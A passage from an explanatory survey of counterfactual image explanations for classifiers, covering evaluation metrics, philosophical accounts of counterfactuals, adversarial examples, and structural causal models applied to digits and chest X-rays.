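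FID, which compares image statistics, has a related weakness because a counterfactual shares most of its pixels with its original. An untouched copy of the collection would get a perfect score of 0. A corrected version, sFID, splits the images into two halves, compares the counterfactuals from one half with the originals from the other, and averages over ten random splits. Qiao and colleagues' results for smiles show that this correction matters.

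| Method, smile task | Answers changed | LPIPS | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 90.0% | 0.169 | 15.8 | 26.8 |
| ACE | 77.5% | 0.035 | 5.9 | 38.2 |
| CECAS | 97.9% | 0.033 | 3.9 | 26.6 |

ACE's images are far more realistic than DiME's by FID but less realistic by sFID. Both scores measure whole sets of images, so they can't be used to find a single impossible face in a large set of good ones.

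Sparsity scores measure how few attributes an edit changes. Bender and colleagues use a network that estimates all 40 CelebA attributes. They divide the average change in the other attributes by the largest change, then subtract the result from 1. If hair colour changes by 4 units and every other attribute by 1, the sparsity is 0.75. Dividing by the largest change makes the score independent of the edit's size, so a barely visible edit can be perfectly sparse. The score also covers only edits that change the classifier's answer. On the pictures of squares, ACE had the highest sparsity of any method, 99.5%, but changed the answer for only 3.4% of them.

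Lists of attributes can also show what changed. Goldwasser and Hooker average the change in each attribute's predicted value over 100 counterfactuals. For a classifier of apparent sex, lipstick and heavy make-up changed most. Such averages might reveal the role of beards in the blond classifier without anybody inspecting hundreds of faces. But they only cover attributes that somebody has labelled. In one of their examples, the search visibly shortened a person's hair, but this didn't appear in the scores because CelebA has no label for hair length.

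Human judgement would be the natural remedy, but several of these papers use substitutes. Qiao and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to score counterfactuals from 1 to 10 for validity, sparsity, closeness and realism. On one set of smiles, CECAS scored 8.24 and ACE 8.14. A person or a model can judge from a picture whether a face is believable and whether the edit makes sense, but not which features the classifier used. A sensible edit may score highly because it matches what the judge expected.

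An image editor that simply recoloured blond hair a natural brown, with no access to the classifier, would do well on nearly every score above. Any reasonable classifier would change its prediction, so the flip rate would be high, and the check network would give the same new prediction. The faces would be realistic, the people would be recognisable, and only one attribute would change. But the editor would return the same pictures for a classifier that uses only hair and for one that also uses beards. The better a generator is at making typical members of the target class, the closer a method built on it can come to behaving like this editor.

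Catching such an editor requires a classifier with a known fault. Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to CelebA photographs so that it correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier that came to rely on the tag. An editor that only changed mouths would never have touched it. A simulated user, who knows the true labels, examined each method's counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the training data. The researchers then retrained the classifier and counted how many of its earlier errors on untampered data had disappeared. SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the errors, ACE's 37.8%, FastDiME's 8.3% and DiME's 3.0%. With another type of classifier, SCE's figure fell to 30.9% and ACE's to 16.0%. The simulated user understands every picture perfectly, so the test measures how much information the counterfactuals contain, and a real person might extract much less of it.

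## What makes a counterfactual image a possible one

Most methods for making counterfactual images assume that the result should be possible, but few of the papers define "possible". The term comes from philosophical work on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, the window wouldn't have shattered." Suzy did throw the rock, so nobody can check the statement by looking.

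### Closest worlds and closest inputs

Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed that "If p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true if q holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which p holds. In the worlds most like ours in which Suzy keeps hold of the rock, the window stays whole. In other worlds she keeps hold of it and a hailstorm breaks the window, but those worlds depart further from the facts, so they don't count. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* describes this as the received view and adds that closeness usually depends on how one weights different respects of similarity. As Freiesleben summarises Lewis's weighting, close worlds keep our laws of nature, avoid widespread violations of them, and match our history for as long as possible, while a difference in some particular fact matters little. Lewis admitted that the loose notion of similarity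 remained a weakness of his account.

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, translate this test into machine learning terms. A world becomes a point in the space of inputs, and similarity becomes a distance. They prove that, for suitable distances, a counterfactual about a classifier is true exactly when the smallest change to the input that makes the if-clause true also makes the classifier give the stated answer. In their simplest case, every feature is present or absent, and the distance is the number of features that differ. This assumes that the features are independent and include everything causally relevant, and they concede that both assumptions are false for typical learning algorithms.

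The translation to images leaves out the laws and history of a world. A dropped glass breaks in the nearest worlds because those worlds also have gravity and a hard floor. A distance between arrays of pixels includes no such constraints, so it doesn't ensure that a shadow stays attached to the object that casts it.

Closeness also serves a different purpose in Lewis's account than in the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. For Lewis, a speaker supplies p, and closeness determines which worlds decide whether q would have followed. The search starts from q, the desired output, and looks for a p. Once it has found an image x′, the statement "if the input had been x′, the classifier would have output 'ostrich'" is true however far x′ is from the original image, because x′ specifies the input completely. Distance only determines which of many true statements to present. An adversarial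 example therefore supports a true counterfactual about the classifier, and if it fails to explain the output, the reason must be something other than the counterfactual being false.

### The argument from impossibility

The remark by Wachter and colleagues that a counterfactual should come from a possible world suggests an argument:

1. A counterfactual explanation has to describe a possible input.
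2. An adversarial image is not a possible input.
3. So an adversarial image does not explain the classifier's answer.

The argument works only if "possible" means the same thing in both premises, which is hard to ensure. If every array of pixel values counts as possible, adversarial images do too. If only images likely to appear in an ordinary photo collection count, adversarial images probably don't, but then it is unclear why an explanation should be limited to likely images.

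Browne and Swift reject the claim that adversarial images are impossible. They grant that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance, but point out that manipulated images are common and that somebody may plant an adversarial one on purpose. Other researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with cheap cameras, and still fooled the classifiers. Even if nobody built the classifier for such images, they are still possible, and anyone looking for faults has to consider unintended inputs.

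Browne and Swift think adversarial images lack meaning. A bank's counterfactual about income helps an applicant because she knows what income is, though the computation would be the same if the columns had no labels. For images, Browne and Swift suggest stating counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal units, if researchers can find out what the units respond to. In their invented example, a unit that generally responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and the network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if the activation had been 0.87. Many units have no such clear interpretation, however, and Browne and Swift cite one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

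Freiesleben objects that meaningful inputs don't rule out adversarial examples. In his loan example, an applicant tricks the bank's model by claiming two more pets than she has, and everybody understands what a pet is. He distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals mainly by misclassification, and defends this with a thought experiment about a classifier that gives the right label to every input that has one. A search can still find the nearest image with a different answer, such as a 3 changed into a 9, but no image can fool this classifier. It has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing. His definition of adversarial examples also excludes static that a network classifies as a cat, because static has no true label to get wrong.

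The thought experiment separates the two concepts, but it doesn't settle which images explain a decision. One input can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. Claiming two more pets is both if that is the smallest change that works, since the claim deceives the bank and also reveals that its model uses the number of pets. Freiesleben regards misclassified counterfactuals as useful for contesting decisions and finding bugs. He also defines a counterfactual explanation as a humanly understandable presentation of a counterfactual, which brings back much of what Browne and Swift asked for.

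Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that leaving the data manifold does not distinguish adversarial examples from explanations, because generators can make adversarial examples that lie on it. But they argue that a better distance can distinguish them, and support this with results from their method, which measures paths by the features of a robust classifier. They give a counterfactual a positive score if it lands among real images of the target class in a robust feature space, and a negative score if it lands in a mixed or wrong neighbourhood. On animal pictures, their method averaged 0.74, while REVISE, an older method that searches through a generator's codes, averaged −0.48. Their method scored only 0.42 in the paper's separate comparison of robust networks, so the size of its advantage is less certain than its direction.

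This is a fair answer to the claim that no distance can help, but the distance still relies on meaning, because the robust network was trained on images labelled with human categories. Zaher and colleagues also warn that the network is robust only near images like those it was trained on. Its features were learned from ImageNet, so they may not separate meaningful changes from meaningless ones in, say, chest X-rays.

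### Four meanings of "possible"

Part of the disagreement arises because "possible" can mean four things. An image may be likely, meaning that its kind is common in the training data; recordable, meaning that a camera could produce it; reachable, meaning that some change in the original scene, together with its effects, would lead to it; or describable, meaning that a person could say in ordinary words what has changed. In four test cases, an image is possible in some of these senses but not in others.

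| Image | Likely | Recordable | Reachable | Describable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed adversarial photograph | no | yes | only by putting a print in front of the camera | no |
| Cow on a beach | no | yes | yes, by moving the cow | yes |
| Retouched portrait | yes, among celebrity pictures | only from a print or screen | not fully | yes |
| Chest X-ray with the disease removed | yes | yes | depends on what else changes | yes |

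A camera can photograph a print of almost any image, including static or an adversarial image, so requiring an image to be recordable excludes little. Freiesleben notes, however, that poor printing, different colours or a changed angle may spoil an adversarial attack. One could require the camera to face the thing itself rather than a picture of it. That would exclude the adversarial photograph of a dog, since no ordinary change to the dog would produce that exact pattern in a photograph. But it would also exclude posters and screenshots, which many classifiers have to handle.

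Suppose the training photographs show cows only in pasture, and we suspect that a classifier recognises them by the grass. An image of a cow on a beach is a good test because it changes the ground and keeps the cow. A rule that allowed only likely images would exclude it, since cows on beaches are rare. But the image might still pass if a density model were used to measure likelihood, because smooth sand may well get a higher density than long grass.

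A portrait retoucher may smooth away every pore, leaving skin that no camera would record from a living face. A generator trained on many such portraits will learn to make them, and an edited face with flawless skin will count as likely.

Of the four meanings, only describability rules out the adversarial print and allows the other three images. This supports Browne and Swift, but describability alone isn't enough. "The same chest without the disease" is easy to describe, and many realistic X-rays may fit that description. Only some of them resemble what this patient's chest would have looked like.

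### Changing a cause and keeping the rest

A structural causal model can determine which X-ray that is, if the model is right. It has a set of variables, each with a formula that computes it from its direct causes and a background term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) used neural networks as the formulas so one of the variables could be an image.

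They tested the idea on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes made a digit brighter:

t = 0.5 + ε_T

i = 191 · S(0.5 · ε_I + 2t − 5) + 64

The variable t is the thickness of the strokes, and i is the brightness, which can approach 255. The function S(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The background term ε_I comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε_T comes from a skewed distribution with mean 2. Together, t, i and the shape of the handwriting determine the image.

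Take a digit with thickness 2 and brightness 136, and ask what it would have looked like with thickness 3. The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction works out the background terms from what we observe. A typical digit of thickness 2 has a brightness of 115, and a brightness of 136 requires ε_I = 1.
2. Action sets the thickness to 3, whatever would normally have determined it.
3. Prediction runs the remaining formulas with the old background terms. With ε_I still equal to 1, the brightness becomes 220.

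A typical digit of thickness 3 has a brightness of 204, so this one is still brighter than usual. Keeping the background terms makes the answer specific to this digit rather than to thick digits in general.

For the image itself, Pawlowski and colleagues used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder supplies a code z for the handwriting, and its decoder supplies an average picture μ for any code, thickness and brightness. In their set-up the counterfactual image is

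x̃ = x + μ(z, t̃, ĩ) − μ(z, t, i)

where t̃ and ĩ are the new thickness and brightness. The formula adds only the difference between two decoder pictures to the original pixels, so fine details survive even if the decoder would blur them.

If we instead set the same digit's brightness to 220, its thickness stays at 2, because in this model thickness causes brightness and not the reverse. The counterfactual image is a thin, very bright digit. Such digits are almost absent from the data, because they need an ε_I of about 5, which a Gaussian exceeds about once in three million draws. A generator that had learned only which properties go together would also thicken the strokes, since bright digits are usually thick. Its image would be much closer to the data, but it would not be the correct counterfactual.

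Because Pawlowski and colleagues knew the true formulas, they could compare each model's counterfactuals with the correct ones. They raised the thickness by 2 and measured the average error per pixel. The error was 17.6 for the full causal model, 31.8 for a model that changed the thickness but not the brightness, and 41.6 for a model whose images depended on neither.

The question about brightness has another defensible reading. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) compares an intervention to a small miracle, which breaks one causal law and leaves the past alone. It formalises an alternative that keeps every law and changes the background terms instead, so that causes can change along with effects. For the digit, this means finding new values of ε_T and ε_I that produce a brightness of 220. If we minimise the combined length of the two changes, measured in standard deviations, the thickness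 rises to about 2.9. This is the answer if we want to know how the digit might have come to be that bright, whereas the thickness is 2 if somebody turns up the brightness. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) brings backtracking to deep causal models.

Wachter and colleagues liken their method more to the "mini-surgeries" of Judea Pearl, who developed the mathematics of interventions, than to Lewis's miracles. Their search sets input variables directly, regardless of what would have caused the new values. For a photograph, this means setting each pixel separately.

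### A realistic X-ray that answers the wrong question

The difference matters in practice for medical images. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) distinguishes causal counterfactuals from "image counterfactuals", which alter a picture without necessarily modelling causes. The researchers used 187,000 chest X-rays to study pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In their causal model, age makes effusion more likely, and both age and effusion reduce lung volume. Removing the fluid should therefore let the lungs expand without changing the patient's age.

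They compared three ways of treating the other variables when an edit changes one variable. They used a separate network that estimates age from the X-ray to see whether an edit had changed the patient's apparent age. When they edited age itself, they checked whether the effusion had changed with it by inferring the new age from the effusion visible in the edited image.

| Treatment of the other variables | Change in apparent age after an edit to effusion (years) | Change in apparent age after an edit to lung size (years) | Error in the age inferred from effusion, after an edit to age (years) |
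|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | 3.5 | 3.7 | 23.7 |
| Updated by statistical association | 9.7 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| Updated along causal arrows | 3.8 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Apparent age changes by about 3.5 years even when the method holds age fixed, and this change is probably error in the generator or the age estimator. The association method changes apparent age by almost ten years. In the data, patients with effusion average 63.1 years old and the others 58.7, so a generator that follows associations tends to make a patient look younger when it removes the fluid. If a classifier then changes its answer, nobody can tell whether it responded to the fluid or to signs of age. Holding everything else fixed avoids this problem but fails when the change should affect other features, as the last column shows.

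Measures of image quality are a poor guide to such errors. In models trained with labels for only 1% of the X-rays, the association method had the worst FID of the three (2.22, against 1.82 for the method that holds the other variables fixed and 1.73 for the causal method) but the best LPIPS (0.135, against 0.147 and 0.150). *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) also warns that sharper images alone don't justify a causal reading. Separate checks are needed to show that the requested change happened, that its effects followed, and that everything else stayed the same.

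Causal methods also have a serious weakness, because someone has to specify which variables cause which. Ibrahim and colleagues cite clinical evidence that age contributes to effusion, but in their experiments they simply assume that it does. When they reversed the causal directions in a test on coloured digits, the causal method did as badly as the worse of the other two methods in every comparison. Even with the intended directions, editing lung size wrongly changed the effusion status in about 30% of X-rays.

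Pawlowski and colleagues add that their method requires data on every variable in the model and assumes that no hidden cause affects two of them. Different mechanisms may also fit the same data and give different counterfactuals. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) cites a condition that rules this out in models without hidden common causes: each variable must strictly rise, or strictly fall, with its background term. This condition is easy to state for brightness but harder to state for a whole image. Direct checks are rare because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a change. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest comparing a counterfactual about age with a second brain scan taken some years later.

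Later work has mostly kept the three steps and replaced the image generator. *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (2025) uses an autoencoder with several levels of codes, *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses a text-to-image diffusion model, and *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses flow matching. Better generators make sharper images, but they don't add missing arrows to the causal graph or correct wrong ones.

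### Faithful to the classifier or faithful to the data

A causal model of a patient's chest differs from a causal model of the classifier. The classifier's output depends only on the pixels, so any change to the pixels is a legitimate experiment on the classifier, even if no chest could produce the resulting image. Freiesleben similarly separates explanations of a model from explanations of the process it models.

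The two kinds of faithfulness can conflict. Suppose that in every training photograph, cows stand on grass and camels stand on sand. Let a be how cow-like the animal is and g be how grassy the ground is, both from 0 to 1, and suppose the data contain only images with a = g. One classifier answers "cow" when a is above ½, a second when g is above ½, and a third when the average of a and g is above ½. They agree on every image in the data. A search confined to such images will therefore replace a cow on grass with the same camel on sand for all three classifiers, so nobody could tell from the counterfactual that the second classifier ignores the animal.

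For any data manifold, if two classifiers agree everywhere on it, the nearest on-manifold counterfactuals are the same for both, however much the classifiers differ elsewhere. This may be a problem because classifiers are sometimes given images off the manifold, such as a photo of a cow on a beach.

An unrestricted search can detect the difference, because changing g alone affects only some of the classifiers. With a real network, though, the search usually returns a faint pattern rather than a clear picture of a cow on sand. The pattern is accurate evidence of what the classifier responds to, but nobody can tell from it whether the grass matters.

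Someone debugging a classifier should put faithfulness to the classifier first. A useful search allows unlikely combinations, such as a bearded woman with fair hair, as long as a person can describe the change. An unrestricted search is also worth running to measure how small a change can alter the classifier's answer, though the resulting image is not meant for interpretation. Someone debugging has no reason to discard misclassified results, since those are what they are looking for.

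A counterfactual given as advice to a person affected by a decision has to describe a situation that person can reach. Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who learns that she would have been accepted if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. By the time she has managed both, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age or because it has changed its model. A counterfactual that leaves out such consequences may be bad advice even though it is true of the model.

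When a classifier diagnoses a patient, the aim is to improve her health, not to change the classifier's answer. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions that can be checked against an independent fact from decisions that create the fact, such as a bank's approval of a loan. Classifying a patient as healthy does not make her well, so a counterfactual X-ray helps her only if the change in her chest that would produce it would also improve her health. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out of their method partly because such models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, but they thought causal models might help doctors choose a treatment.

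For a person who wants to contest a decision, the most valuable counterfactual may be about something she cannot change, such as her race. Asher and colleagues describe a woman on €50,000 a year who is told that she would have got a loan if she earned €100,000. It may also be true that a man on her salary would have got the loan. In that case, telling her only about income hides her grounds for a complaint. An image method that returns only the most realistic change can hide a classifier's bias in the same way, so a person contesting the classifier's answer should see several counterfactuals, including some with combinations of features that are rare in the training data.
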